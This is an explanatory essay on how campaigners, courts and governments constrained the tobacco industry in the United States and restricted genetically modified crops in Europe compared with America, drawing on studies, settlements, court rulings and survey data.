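DuPont could give up CFCs because they brought in little of its revenue and it could sell substitutes. Cigarette makers had neither advantage, so any demand that would reduce smoking threatened most of their profits. From 1990, American campaigners put pressure on them through investors, courts and legislatures. Investors never imposed a limit on the industry. State officials obtained one by suing, and legislatures reduced smoking substantially, mostly by making cigarettes more expensive.

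### Harvard and the City University of New York

In 1988, before selling its tobacco shares, Harvard wrote to the companies to ask how they informed smokers of the risks in countries with little regulation. Some companies did not provide the information. Others had decided against following the World Health Organization's marketing code, or disputed that tobacco causes disease. According to Harvard University's *Harvard's Investment Policy with Regard to Tobacco* (2024), Harvard concluded that it could not change the companies' marketing by remaining a shareholder. It also did not want to be associated with them, and it finished selling early in 1990.

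Harvard's sale became public that May, just as the trustees of the City University of New York voted 9 to 2 to sell too. *Harvard and CUNY Shedding Stocks in Tobacco* (Lewin, 1990) reported that City University held about $3.5 million of tobacco shares. Harvard would not say how much it had sold, but in June 1989 it had owned almost $60 million of stock in Philip Morris and U.S. Tobacco (Morgan, *SPH Students Urge End To Harvard Tobacco Ties*). These were small sums for an industry whose largest company was worth tens of billions of dollars. A Philip Morris vice president told Lewin that shareholders could choose their stocks by any criteria they liked.

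Campaigners had just founded the Tobacco Divestment Project in Boston to promote divestment to hospitals, universities and public pension funds. Seven states sold tobacco shares between 1996 and 2000, while attempts in at least 18 others failed, according to SourceWatch's *Divestment of tobacco industry funds*. These campaigns asked investors to stop profiting from tobacco but asked nothing of the companies, so Philip Morris could not end them by granting a demand.

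### How Philip Morris fought divestment

Philip Morris still took divestment seriously because it feared it would be isolated if respected institutions publicly rejected it. Lawsuits later forced the company to release its internal documents, and Nathaniel Wander and Ruth Malone of the University of California, San Francisco, used them to reconstruct how it responded.

Philip Morris reminded Johns Hopkins and Yale of its donations and research grants, alternately offering more research money and hinting that it might withdraw what it gave. It also invited both universities to spend their profits from tobacco shares on research coordinated with the industry's own research body. Johns Hopkins sold its shares anyway, but Philip Morris limited the consequences. Yale kept its shares, according to UCSF's *Secret tobacco industry documents show Philip Morris worked to preserve financial ties*.

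Philip Morris argued to public pension funds that trustees had a duty to seek the best return and should leave social policy to others. To support this with financial evidence, it commissioned a report from Wilshire Associates, an influential investment adviser. Wilshire had recently told Washington State's investment board that any value tobacco shares added to a portfolio was too small to measure. Less than a year later, its report for Philip Morris appeared to praise tobacco as an investment (Wander and Malone, 2007, *Keeping Public Institutions Invested in Tobacco*).

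Philip Morris then used the report to oppose divestment. By January 2001 Wilshire was also the investment consultant to the University of California, whose regents were about to vote on selling its tobacco shares. Wilshire made no recommendation, but warned of a "slippery slope" if the university excluded more and more kinds of stock, according to the Daily Bruin (2001). The university sold them that year. Philip Morris had more success elsewhere, and some states passed laws that made it harder for public funds to exclude tobacco.

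### What the sales achieved

The best account of divestment's financial effects comes from CalPERS, California's public employees' pension fund and the largest in the country. In 2000 it decided to sell the tobacco shares that its own staff managed. Those staff reviewed the decision in *Review of Tobacco Restrictions* (2016) and reported no discernible effect on the industry's market value, access to capital or financial performance. They also knew of no convincing evidence that divestment had reduced smoking, which had been falling in the United States since the 1960s.

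Wilshire estimated that by the end of 2014 CalPERS had missed out on more than $3 billion by selling its tobacco shares. Between the end of 2002 and mid-2016, tobacco shares worldwide returned about 915 percent, compared with 162 percent for the whole market.

CalPERS staff wanted permission to buy tobacco shares again, so they had a reason to emphasise the costs of divestment. They mentioned the main counter-argument, from the tobacco researcher Stanton Glantz, that divestment helps make the industry socially unacceptable and so discourages young people from starting to smoke. Neither side had a measurement of that effect.

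The CalPERS investment committee rejected its staff's advice by 9 votes to 3 and sold the remaining $550 million in tobacco investments (CBS News, *CalPERS Votes To Sell All Tobacco Stocks*). This time the sale was well timed. *Evaluating the financial case for investing in, or divesting from, tobacco investments* (Evans, Sayed and Van Walbeek, 2024) found that all nine large tobacco companies it followed did worse than their home stock markets between 2016 and 2023, after doing better from 2008 to 2016.

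By August 2024, 210 financial institutions managing more than $18 trillion had signed a pledge to avoid tobacco. Tobacco share prices fell, but cigarette sales were falling and regulation was tightening over the same years, and Evans and colleagues do not separate the effect of divestment from these other influences. Divestment on that scale may have raised the companies' costs slightly, though nobody has shown that it changed how they made or sold cigarettes.

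### Boycotts and shareholder proposals

Boycotts were weak against cigarettes because smokers were addicted and non-smokers had no purchases to withhold. Campaigners could get around this with Philip Morris because it also owned Kraft foods and Miller beer. In 1990 AIDS activists boycotted Marlboro cigarettes and Miller over the company's support for Jesse Helms, a senator hostile to gay rights. They ended the boycott a year later after Philip Morris promised more money for AIDS organisations, though it did not break with Helms.

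Public criticism did stop one product. In January 1990 R. J. Reynolds was about to launch Uptown, a menthol cigarette aimed mainly at Black smokers. Community groups in Philadelphia, where Reynolds planned to test the brand, organised against it, and the federal health secretary, Louis Sullivan, accused the company of promoting "a culture of cancer". Reynolds cancelled Uptown within days. The brand had not yet gone on sale, however, and the company continued to sell other menthol cigarettes.

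That spring, shareholders voted for the first time on whether their companies should leave the tobacco business, after the Securities and Exchange Commission required the companies to put the question on their ballots. The proposals to end tobacco sales by 2000 all failed. Shareholders of Philip Morris International were still filing proposals in 2024, but in one of them they asked only for a report on the company's lobbying (ICCR (2024)).

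### How the states won a settlement

Smokers had sued cigarette companies since the 1950s and almost always lost, because juries thought the smokers had chosen to smoke. In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued on the grounds that the state had not chosen to smoke but had still paid to treat poor smokers through Medicaid, a public insurance programme. Other states brought similar suits. During the litigation the companies had to hand over documents showing that they had obscured what they knew about addiction and disease.

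In June 1997 the companies and the attorneys general agreed on a settlement of $368.5 billion over 25 years. It would have given the companies some protection from lawsuits and confirmed federal authority over tobacco, so it needed an act of Congress. Senators made the resulting bill more expensive for the companies and removed much of the legal protection. The companies withdrew their support and advertised heavily against the bill, which died in the Senate in June 1998.

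The attorneys general then negotiated a smaller deal that did not need Congress. Four states had already settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest cigarette companies, which agreed to pay $206 billion over 25 years. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* calls this the largest payment to the public by any industry in history. The payments continue beyond the 25 years for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. In 2024 the states received about $6.9 billion, including payments under the four earlier settlements, according to KFF's *Actual Tobacco Settlement Payments Received by the States (in millions)*.

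The agreement also restricted marketing. The companies gave up billboards, advertisements on public transport, cartoon characters, branded clothing and payments to put cigarettes in films. They promised not to target young people, and they closed the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying organisation.

The 1998 Master Settlement Agreement was a contract, and its marketing limits bind only the companies that signed it. But the state attorneys general who won it were using a public power to sue, and state courts can enforce it. In 2002 a California judge ordered R. J. Reynolds to pay $20 million for advertising in magazines with many teenage readers. An appeals court agreed that the company had broken the agreement but sent the size of the penalty back for reconsideration.

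In one respect the settlement contract achieved more than a law could have. Massachusetts tried to ban outdoor tobacco advertising near schools and playgrounds, but the US Supreme Court struck down the rules in 2001. It held that a federal statute overrode them for cigarettes and that freedom of speech protected advertisements for cigars and smokeless tobacco. Companies that had signed the contract could not use either defence, because they had already agreed to give up their billboards.

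The federal government won less from its own lawsuit. In 2006 a judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public, but an appeals court had already ruled out making them surrender past profits. The main remedy was an order to publish corrective statements, and appeals delayed the first of these until November 2017.

### The settlement's side effects

The companies covered the cost by charging smokers more. In the week of the agreement, they raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. This discouraged smoking, as a tax would have, but it also meant shareholders paid much less than the headline figure.

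The industry's payments to the states rise and fall with cigarette shipments, so the states earn more if people keep smoking. Many states also borrowed against future payments. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might be unable to make its next payment to the states. More than 30 attorneys general, whose offices had sued the industry a few years before, then asked the judge to reduce the bond. He did, and the state's highest court later overturned the ruling.

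The agreement also encouraged each state to protect the companies from cheaper competitors by passing a law that made manufacturers outside the settlement set aside a similar sum for every cigarette they sold. A state that failed to enforce its law could lose part of its payments.

Two of the campaigners' hopes for the settlement went largely unmet. The agreement did not require states to spend the money on reducing smoking, and the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids complains that they use far too little of it for this purpose. The companies also increased their spending on advertising and promotion, from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.1 billion in 2003 according to federal figures, as they moved their money from billboards to price discounts.

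### Taxes, smoke-free laws and a treaty

Legislatures mostly targeted smokers and the places where they smoked, not the manufacturers. Between 2000 and 2009, 46 states raised their cigarette taxes, and the average state tax rose from 42 cents a pack to $1.34. The number of states that banned smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars rose from zero in 2000 to 21 by the end of 2009. *Stuck in Neutral* (Holmes, King and Babb, 2016) shows that progress then slowed. Over the next five years, the average tax rose by only 20 cents, and five more states adopted full bans.

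State cigarette taxes varied widely in 2014, from 17 cents a pack in Missouri to $4.35 in New York. Because states set these taxes as fixed dollar amounts, inflation erodes their value unless lawmakers raise them. California's legislature left its tax unchanged for more than 15 years, until voters added $2 a pack by ballot measure in 2016.

The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, adopted in 2003, commits its members to measures such as taxes, warnings and advertising bans. The treaty has no penalties for countries that fail to act, and the United States signed but never ratified it. Even so, the number of countries with at least one tobacco policy at the level the organization recommends grew from 44 in 2007 to 151 in 2023. The treaty probably helped, though some governments would have acted without it.

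### How many smokers did these laws prevent?

*The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence* (Flor, Reitsma and colleagues, 2021) compared 175 countries between 2009 and 2017. The World Health Organization scores each country's smoking bans, health warnings and advertising bans from 2, the weakest, to 5, the strictest. The researchers used these scores, and the price of cigarettes relative to income, to predict the share of people who smoked a year later. Each extra point for health warnings was associated with about 2 percent fewer smokers. Moving from the weakest warnings to the strictest would therefore correspond to a fall of about 6 percent, for example from 20 percent of adults to just under 19.

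They then changed the policies in the model and recalculated smoking in 2017 for the 155 countries with enough data. If all of them had adopted the strictest rules in 2009 and raised the price of a pack to at least $7.73, adjusted for local purchasing power, there would have been about 100 million fewer smokers, or 11 percent of the 924 million these countries had. Higher prices alone, or the three other policies alone, would have achieved about half of this. If policies had instead stayed as they were in 2008, there would have been about 30 million more smokers than there actually were.

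These estimates come from correlations. Countries often pass strict laws when the public is already turning against smoking, which would make the laws look more effective than they are. But the estimates could also be too low, because the scores are based on the text of a law and not its enforcement, and a one-year delay may be too short to show a law's full effect.

SimSmoke, a computer model of the American population, starts with the people alive in 1993, grouped by age, sex and whether they smoked. Each year some start smoking, some quit or relapse, and some die. Policies change these rates by amounts taken from earlier research. A 10 percent rise in price, for instance, reduces smoking by 4 percent among people under 18 but only 1 percent among those aged 35 to 64.

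Levy, Yuan and Li (2018), in *The US SimSmoke tobacco control policy model*, ran the model with the policies that governments adopted and again with every policy frozen at its 1993 level. In the frozen version 20.9 percent of men smoked cigarettes in 2017, compared with 13.6 percent in the other. (These figures leave out the few who also used smokeless tobacco.) The difference is a reduction of about 35 percent. They then changed one policy at a time:

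| Policy changed after 1993 | Reduction in men's smoking by 2017 |
|---|---|
| Prices | 24.5% |
| Smoke-free laws | 4.0% |
| Help with quitting | 3.4% |
| Enforcement of age limits | 2.0% |
| Media campaigns | 0.6% |
| Advertising restrictions | 0.5% |
| All of them together | 34.8% |

SimSmoke calculates the combined effect of these policies from assumptions about what each one does, so it cannot show that they work. Its results can, however, be checked against surveys. For 2015 it predicted that 14.2 percent of men would smoke, and the survey found 14.9 percent. It overestimated the decline in smoking before 2002 and underestimated it after 2011, when e-cigarettes may have drawn some smokers away from cigarettes.

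The figure for prices reflects lawsuits as well as legislation, because Levy and colleagues used the average retail price, which includes both taxes and the increases that companies made to pay for the settlement. The model also leaves out the effect of the settlement's marketing limits, since it treats advertising rules as unchanged until 2009. The lawsuits may therefore have reduced smoking by more than the table shows.

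The tobacco industry now sells far fewer cigarettes in its old markets. Evans and colleagues found that sales by Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, fell by about half between 2008 and 2023. For years tobacco companies made up for falling sales by raising prices. Most of the nine companies maintained or increased their profit per cigarette until 2016, but several could not do so afterward.

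### State laws that displaced stricter local ones

Tobacco companies also used legislatures to remove limits. Cities and counties passed many of the first smoke-free rules. Victor Crawford, a former lobbyist for the Tobacco Institute, said in 1995 that the industry could never win locally, because the health campaigners were neighbours and friends of the councillors. So its first priority was a state law that took the power to regulate smoking away from local governments. Such laws often contained mild restrictions, so legislators could vote for them and still say they had acted against smoking.

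At the end of 2004, 19 states, including Washington, barred local governments from passing smoking rules stricter than the state's for restaurants or some workplaces. When the health board in Pierce County, south of Seattle, banned smoking in all indoor public places, Washington's supreme court ruled in 2005 that state law did not allow it. Later that year, voters replaced the state law with one of the strictest in the country. Several other states repealed similar provisions, and by the end of 2009 only 12 still had them.

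Weak state laws can also persist without displacing other rules. Holmes and colleagues note that states are slow to strengthen partial restrictions once they pass them. No one seems to have estimated how many people kept smoking because a state blocked a local rule, so the harm from these laws is hard to compare with the gains in the table.

### Why Philip Morris wanted federal regulation

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers. Tobacco companies, including Philip Morris, sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that authority. Philip Morris then spent much of the next decade lobbying for a law that would give the FDA that authority.

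Congress passed that law, the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, in 2009. It lets the FDA set standards for cigarettes and decide whether companies may sell new ones. It also restricts sponsorship, self-service displays and vending machines, and bans most flavours, but not menthol. The FDA cannot ban cigarettes altogether or reduce their nicotine to zero.

Philip Morris's competitors thought it wanted to protect its market share, and they called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". Marlboro accounted for about two in five cigarettes sold in the United States, and limits on advertising make it harder for smaller brands to win customers from a leader. The act also let companies keep selling products that were on the market in early 2007, but they needed permission to sell new ones. Within months, Reynolds and Lorillard sued over the marketing restrictions. Philip Morris did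 not join them.

Philip Morris's internal documents suggest that it also wanted to repair its reputation. Mike Szymanczyk, who became chief executive of its American tobacco business in 1997, concluded from the state lawsuits that the company was "out of alignment with society's expectations". In 2000 he set up a 23-member task force to work out what good the company did. *The Big Why* (McDaniel and Malone, 2012) describes how the task force considered an apology for the past and much less visible marketing. Senior managers dropped these ideas, and the final mission statement promised returns to the parent company. Accepting a federal regulator would have let Philip Morris look responsible without making such changes itself.

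Alternatively, Philip Morris may have expected regulation anyway and wanted to influence its content. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence* quotes a 1999 presentation that called less harmful products a "critical regulatory issue" and described working with regulators on how to measure harm as desirable. An approved claim of lower risk could have been worth a great deal to a company developing such products. Philip Morris was less cooperative when it had not helped to design the rules. To make opposition look broad and local, it recruited trade associations to fight a Massachusetts requirement to disclose cigarette ingredients, according to *Hiding in the Shadows*.

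These motives are compatible, and the documents do not show which mattered most. The market-share explanation best fits the split between the companies, since they all had bad reputations and faced regulation. But a law that suits the largest company can still bind it. The FDA can refuse a new product or fine a manufacturer whether or not Philip Morris lobbied for the act.

### Bans that follow a generation

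The 2009 act forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes but leaves states and towns free to restrict their sale. In 2020 Brookline, Massachusetts, banned sales to anyone born in 2000 or later, so the legal age in effect rises every year. Shopkeepers argued that the state's minimum age of 21 overrode the local rule. The state's highest court rejected that argument in March 2024, and other Massachusetts towns have copied Brookline.

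In November 2025 the Maldives became the first country to put a generational ban into force, covering everyone born from 2007 onwards. Britain's House of Commons had voted for a similar ban that March, for people born from 2009. New Zealand had passed one first, in 2022, but a new government repealed it in February 2024, nearly three years before it was due to take effect. The incoming finance minister had said the tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

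## Why did Europe restrict genetically modified crops when the United States did not?

Tobacco companies were defending an old product that millions of people could not easily give up, whereas the companies that sold genetically modified (GM) crops in the 1990s had a new product that few people outside farming had asked for. The GM companies had altered the plants' genes, usually so the crops could survive a weedkiller or make their own insecticide. This saved farmers work and money, but shoppers got much the same food at much the same price.

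Farmers worldwide planted 1.7 million hectares of GM crops in 1996 and 39.9 million in 1999, mostly in the United States, according to Mohorčich's *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us about the Adoption* (2018). By 1999, European supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their food, and the European Union (EU) had stopped approving new GM crops.

Schurman and Munro's *Ideas, thinkers, and social networks* (2006) traces the movement against GM crops to the United States in the 1970s. Europeans also did not reject the food at first. In the summer of 1996, a British tomato paste outsold its competitors even though its label said the tomatoes were "genetically altered". This evidence weakens the common explanation that European food culture caused the difference.

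### How opposition grew

In March 1996 British ministers admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people who ate beef, after years of insisting that beef was safe. The admission made official assurances about food harder to believe, although the disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. That autumn the first American genetically modified soybeans reached European ports. Exporters had mixed them with ordinary beans, so food companies could not tell which kind they were buying. In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and the press was soon discussing cloned humans.

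*Agricultural Biotechnology and Public Attitudes in the European Union* (Gaskell 2000) reports a 1999 survey that repeated questions from 1996. Over those three years, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 percent in France and from 33 to 53 percent in Britain.

These percentages exaggerate the change because they leave out everyone without a settled view. The survey asked whether GM food was useful, risky, morally acceptable and worth encouraging, and Gaskell counted only people whose answers fitted one of three consistent patterns, who were fewer than half of respondents in 1999. As a share of all respondents across the EU, consistent opponents rose only from 20 to 24 percent, while consistent supporters fell from 32 to 21 percent. Many former supporters had probably become unsure rather than hostile.

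### Bans and supermarkets

Governments acted before the supermarkets did. In January 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved an insect-resistant maize, and within weeks Austria and Luxembourg had banned it. EU law allowed a country to do this provisionally if new evidence suggested a danger. Wüger (2006), in *Biotech Products WTO Panel Report*, counts nine such bans by six countries. The EU's scientific committees found none of the bans justified, but the governments kept them and the Commission did not take any country to court.

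The British government supported the technology, so campaigners there concentrated on retailers. In March 1998 Iceland, a small supermarket chain whose chief executive belonged to Greenpeace, said it would stop using genetically modified ingredients in its own-brand food. By the spring of 1999 nearly all the big European supermarkets and food manufacturers had made similar announcements. Gaskell thought they acted more to protect their competitive position than out of concern for safety. The withdrawals also made the public more anxious. People in his focus groups took them as a sign that they had been eating something unsafe for years.

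*Targeting capital* (Schurman and Munro, 2009) explains why retailers were more vulnerable to pressure than seed companies. Monsanto, the best-known seller of modified seed, sold to farmers, so it had no shoppers to lose. Supermarkets could lose shoppers, and in Britain they competed on the quality of their own-brand food. They also had great power over suppliers. The four largest chains made more than 70 percent of British grocery sales, compared with 27 percent for the four largest in the United States, according to *Reading Summaries (9)* (2017), a reader's summary of the article.

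The pressure then moved up the supply chain. Supermarkets told food manufacturers to avoid modified soy, and the manufacturers told their ingredient suppliers, who told the grain traders. Farmers who feared they could not sell a modified crop did not buy the seed. At each step the seller needed the buyer more than the buyer needed that seller, because ordinary soy and maize were still available. Soy was also a minor ingredient in most processed food, so conceding cost the supermarkets little, as it did restaurants that switched to cage-free eggs.

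### Five governments stop the approvals

EU rules from 1990 required approval for every crop made by genetic engineering, whatever the engineering had changed. American regulators looked mainly at the finished product, under older laws on food, pesticides and plant pests.

A company applied to one EU country for approval of a crop, and that country's experts assessed it. If another country objected, the Commission consulted a scientific committee and drafted a decision. National officials voted on the draft, and if they could not reach the required majority, the draft went to the countries' ministers in the Council. If the ministers also failed to decide within three months, the Commission could approve the crop itself. The country that had received the application still had to give its written consent.

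Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth used these steps by supplying sympathetic governments with scientific papers and experts, which helped those governments object to applications or ask companies for more data. One activist told Schurman and Munro that the applications were sketchy and easy to criticise. After October 1998 the EU approved no new GM products for more than five years.

Environment ministers met in Luxembourg in June 1999 to revise the law. Denmark, Greece, France, Italy and Luxembourg said they would act to suspend all new approvals until the EU adopted full rules on labelling and traceability (records that follow a crop through the supply chain). Seven other countries promised not to approve any crop until it had been shown to be harmless. eu.dk's *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (1999) reproduces both statements. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither.

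The five countries had 30 of the Council's 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a majority. The Commission could still have approved a crop after three months of deadlock, but it chose not to. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel later attributed the halt to the five governments, the Commission or both, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. Down To Earth's *Moratorium on GMOS* (1999) reported that Germany's environment minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the halt "a de facto moratorium, though legally-speaking we cannot call it that".

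The new approval law followed in 2001. It limited each approval to ten years and required companies to monitor their crops after release. The labelling and traceability rules, which took effect in April 2004, covered food made from a modified crop even if processing had removed all the crop's DNA, as it does in refined oil. They did not cover meat, milk or eggs from animals that had eaten modified feed. In May 2004 the Commission approved a modified sweetcorn, which ended the moratorium.

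The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO in 2003. USTR's *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, the American government's record of the case, reports that in September 2006 the panel found undue delay for 24 of 27 products and ruled that none of the nine national bans rested on a proper risk assessment. By then the EU was approving products again, but the Commission was issuing the approvals alone because ministers kept failing to reach a majority for or against.

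### Did the supermarkets or the governments do the binding?

Britain provides the best evidence that supermarkets helped keep modified food out of Europe. Its government never joined the five that blocked new approvals, and modified soy that the EU had already approved remained legal. Supermarkets still removed it from their own-brand food. Modified food did not return when the EU resumed approvals. Syngenta, which had won approval for its modified sweetcorn, said it had no immediate plans to sell it in Europe.

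The supermarkets could hold suppliers to their policies but were free to drop those policies themselves. In 2013 Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-op stopped requiring their poultry suppliers to use unmodified feed, which had become harder to find. They still kept modified ingredients out of their own-brand food. The labelling law is one likely reason for the difference, since a biscuit that contained modified soy had to carry a label but a chicken that had eaten it did not.

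Planting is a better test of what governments contributed. In 2007 French farmers grew about 22,000 hectares of a Monsanto maize that the EU had approved before the moratorium. The French government banned it in early 2008 and planting stopped, although the supermarkets had not changed their policies. In Spain, where the government allowed the same maize, farmers kept growing it for animal feed.

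Supermarkets therefore did the most to remove genetically modified ingredients from food, and the labelling law later made that harder to reverse. Governments decided which modified crops farmers could plant. But Europe still imports modified crops. The EU buys around 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year from abroad, most of it genetically modified and most of it for animal feed.

Only the governments' limits bound seed companies, because selling an unapproved crop was illegal. The moratorium was a political arrangement that lasted about five years, but the national bans lasted longer. In June 2005 ministers voted to keep the bans, against the Commission's wishes (Luxembourg Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Environment Council* (2005)). Governments later agreed that a country could ban planting for reasons other than health or the environment, such as social and economic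 effects (Council of the EU's *Council reaches political agreement on new rules for growing GMOs* (2014)). This became law in 2015, and 17 countries and four regions used it.

### Political allies and divided power

One researcher, who reviewed the history of these protests and surveyed six historians, concluded that the supermarket campaigns had reinforced an existing trend towards restriction, but that allies in government and decentralised decisions had been more important. The researcher had also taken part in protests against AI and was looking for lessons for them.

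In June 1999 Green politicians ran the environment ministries of Germany, France, Italy and Finland, and the German minister, Jürgen Trittin, chaired the Luxembourg meeting of EU environment ministers. Campaigners could also appeal to 15 national governments and needed to persuade only a few. Once some countries had imposed their own restrictions, seed companies wanted a single EU rule instead of different national ones, and the cautious countries would accept only a strict rule.

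Divided power helped the campaigners because the crops could not be sold until officials approved them, so a deadlock kept them off the market. If a product is already legal, a deadlock protects the seller instead, as it protected American oil companies when the Senate failed to pass a climate bill.

The researcher found no mass demonstrations against GM crops in the late 1990s, but small stunts received a lot of coverage. Activists also destroyed experimental fields, often secretly, which made trials more expensive. Field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The moratorium must have caused part of that fall, because companies had little reason to test crops they could not sell.

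*Consumer activism, EU institutions and global markets* is more cautious about the campaigners' victory. It argues that unusual circumstances let them hold off the European Commission for a time, and predicts that changes in world farm markets will make this harder to repeat.

### How protest affected German drug companies

A decade earlier, German activists had opposed genetic engineering in medicine. Weber, Rao and Thomas (2009), in *From Streets to Suites*, studied how their opposition affected six German drug companies between 1980 and 1990, using 18 interviews, company documents and 295 newspaper articles.

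The German movement against genetic engineering failed by the usual measures. It did not start a consumer boycott, and Germans kept buying imported medicines made by genetic engineering. The law that parliament finally passed in 1990 allowed most of what activists opposed. Executives rejected the activists' arguments, but several companies still invested less in biotechnology in Germany.

Protest weakened the case for biotechnology inside these companies. Managers who championed it risked looking besieged and distracted, so some pushed it less. Scientists worried about their reputations, and a former head of research recalled that some did not tell their children what they worked on. Managers in other divisions, such as chemicals, wanted the same money and could now cite public opposition as a reason not to spend it on biotechnology.

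Protest also made the returns less certain. In the state of Hesse, the Green environment minister, Joschka Fischer, blocked permits for facilities of the drug and chemical company Hoechst, and a later government restored the permits. Hoechst waited four years or more for approval in Frankfurt, while its competitor Boehringer Mannheim got permission to expand in conservative Bavaria within months.

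One executive estimated that launching a drug a year late cut its total return by 30 percent. Suppose a company expects a new drug to return $100 million and a chemical project of the same cost to return $80 million. It would choose the drug, but if it expected protests to delay the launch by a year, the drug's expected return would fall to $70 million and the chemical project would look better. A company that makes only drugs would not have that alternative.

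In 1988 Hoechst decided to put its future biotechnology investments outside Germany. Bayer set up production in Berkeley, California, and BASF chose the Boston area for its main biotechnology research centre. The two companies most focused on drugs, Boehringer Mannheim and Boehringer Ingelheim, kept investing in Germany and launched biotechnology products more successfully in the 1990s.

Weber and colleagues studied only six companies, so they cannot fully separate the possible causes. The diversified companies were also larger, activists targeted them more, and Hoechst and Bayer were close to activist strongholds. But the interviews support the proposed mechanism and show how protest can change an investment decision without persuading anyone that the protesters are right. Much of the work moved abroad, so the movement constrained German biotechnology more than biotechnology as a whole.

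### American potatoes and wheat

American campaigners also won when a crop depended on a few powerful buyers. In the mid-1990s Monsanto introduced a potato that made its own insecticide against the Colorado potato beetle. McDonald's then made three phone calls asking its main suppliers of frozen fries for unmodified potatoes. The calls effectively ended the crop, according to Biofortified's *Gorillas and the future of crop biotechnology* (2013), whose author supports the technology and regrets the outcome. Monsanto stopped selling the potato in 2001.

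Several food manufacturers also dropped modified ingredients around 1999, including the baby-food company Gerber, whose owner, Novartis, was a large seller of modified seed.

For wheat, the most important buyers were abroad. The United States exports around half its wheat, and importers in Europe and Japan had warned that they would refuse a modified kind. Monsanto shelved its weedkiller-resistant wheat in May 2004. Messer, reviewing Schurman and Munro's book *Fighting for the Future of Food*, explains that food companies and eventually farmers feared losing customers. No American regulator had rejected the wheat, and the Food and Drug Administration finished its safety review that July without objecting.

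Soy and maize had no buyer comparable to McDonald's. Most of both crops became animal feed, oil or syrup, and about half of American soybeans were already modified by 1999. American supermarkets had less power over their suppliers than British ones did and were more inclined to side with the biotechnology industry. European restrictions cost American exporters about $300 million a year, according to an industry estimate in CORDIS's *WTO reiterates ruling against EU's defacto GM moratorium*. That was a small amount compared with a maize crop worth nearly $20 billion.

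The United States also had a food scare, and that one did involve a modified crop. In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found taco shells containing StarLink, a maize that regulators had approved only for animals. Kraft recalled the shells, and StarLink's maker, Aventis, took the maize off the market. But neither Congress nor the regulators suspended approvals of other modified crops, so a scare alone cannot explain Europe's restrictions.

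Campaigners and industry groups may have influenced individual American approvals of modified organisms, a possibility that *Lords of the Harvest* (Shon Hiatt and Sangchan Park, 2013) examines. But any influence they had did not produce a moratorium. By September 2013 the Department of Agriculture had approved 96 of the 145 petitions it had received to release modified plants from its controls.

The American retreats were commercial decisions that another company could later reverse. In August 2024 the Department of Agriculture cleared for planting a drought-tolerant, genetically modified wheat from the Argentine company Bioceres.

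### Vermont's label

In May 2014 Vermont passed a law requiring labels on GM food from July 2016, with penalties of up to $1,000 a day for each product. Connecticut and Maine had already passed labelling laws, but theirs would take effect only if enough other states did the same.

Vermont has fewer than 700,000 people, but separate packaging for the state would have been expensive. In early 2016 General Mills, Mars and several other companies said they would label their products nationwide. The industry also lobbied Congress for a single, weaker federal law. President Obama signed one on 29 July 2016, four weeks after Vermont's law took effect. The federal law displaced Vermont's immediately, but companies had until 2022 to comply with it.

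The federal law lets companies replace a plain statement with a symbol or a code that shoppers scan with their phones. The Department of Agriculture cannot fine companies that break the law or order a recall. The department also exempted refined products, such as sugar and oil, if tests could not detect modified DNA in them, but a federal appeals court ruled in October 2025 that the department was wrong to do so. As with the early smoking rules, a law that looked like a concession to campaigners removed a stricter one they had won at a lower level of government.

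The economists Jane Kolodinsky and Jayson Lusk compared surveys from Vermont and the rest of the country, and found that opposition to GM food fell by 19 percent in Vermont after the labels appeared, contrary to the industry's fears. In Europe, where retailers had already promised to avoid modified ingredients, manufacturers changed their recipes so they would not need a label, while American companies mostly kept the ingredients.

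### Safety and the cost of restriction

In 2024 farmers planted about 210 million hectares of GM crops worldwide, roughly 75 million of them in the United States. The EU had fewer than 100,000 hectares, nearly all insect-resistant maize in Spain.

Major scientific reviews have not found that genetically modified food is more dangerous than other food. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 130 research projects it had funded and concluded that genetic engineering was not in itself riskier than conventional breeding. The US National Academies of Sciences reached a similar conclusion about the health effects of existing modified crops in 2016.

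Some of the environmental objections had more substance. The National Academies found that weeds resistant to the weedkiller used with modified crops had become a major problem for farmers. British field trials published in 2003 found less wildlife in fields of modified beet and oilseed rape than in conventional ones, because the weedkiller was so effective. The trials found more wildlife in fields of modified maize than in fields of conventional maize.

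The free-market Institute of Economic Affairs argues in *Not Invented Here #5* that campaigners turned the public against crops that could have reduced the use of farm chemicals. A 2014 review of 147 studies by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim supports part of this argument. On average, farmers who adopted GM crops used 37 percent less pesticide and harvested 22 percent more, with larger gains in poor countries. Insect-resistant crops reduced pesticide use far more than weedkiller-resistant ones did.

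Some of the harm probably fell on people outside Europe. Mohorčich describes how poor countries that exported food to Europe feared losing that market if they grew modified crops. In 2002 Zambia refused American maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, citing doubts about the maize's safety and the risk to Zambian exports. Nobody knows how many farmers would have adopted modified crops if Europe had restricted them less, so estimates of the total harm are very uncertain.

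### Gene editing

Newer gene-editing techniques can alter a plant's own genes without adding any from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the 2001 law covered these plants too. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed to exempt edited plants from most of the GM rules if conventional breeding could also have produced them. Seeds of these plants would carry a label, but food made from them would not. Plants with more extensive changes would still need full approval, and countries could still ban farmers from growing them.

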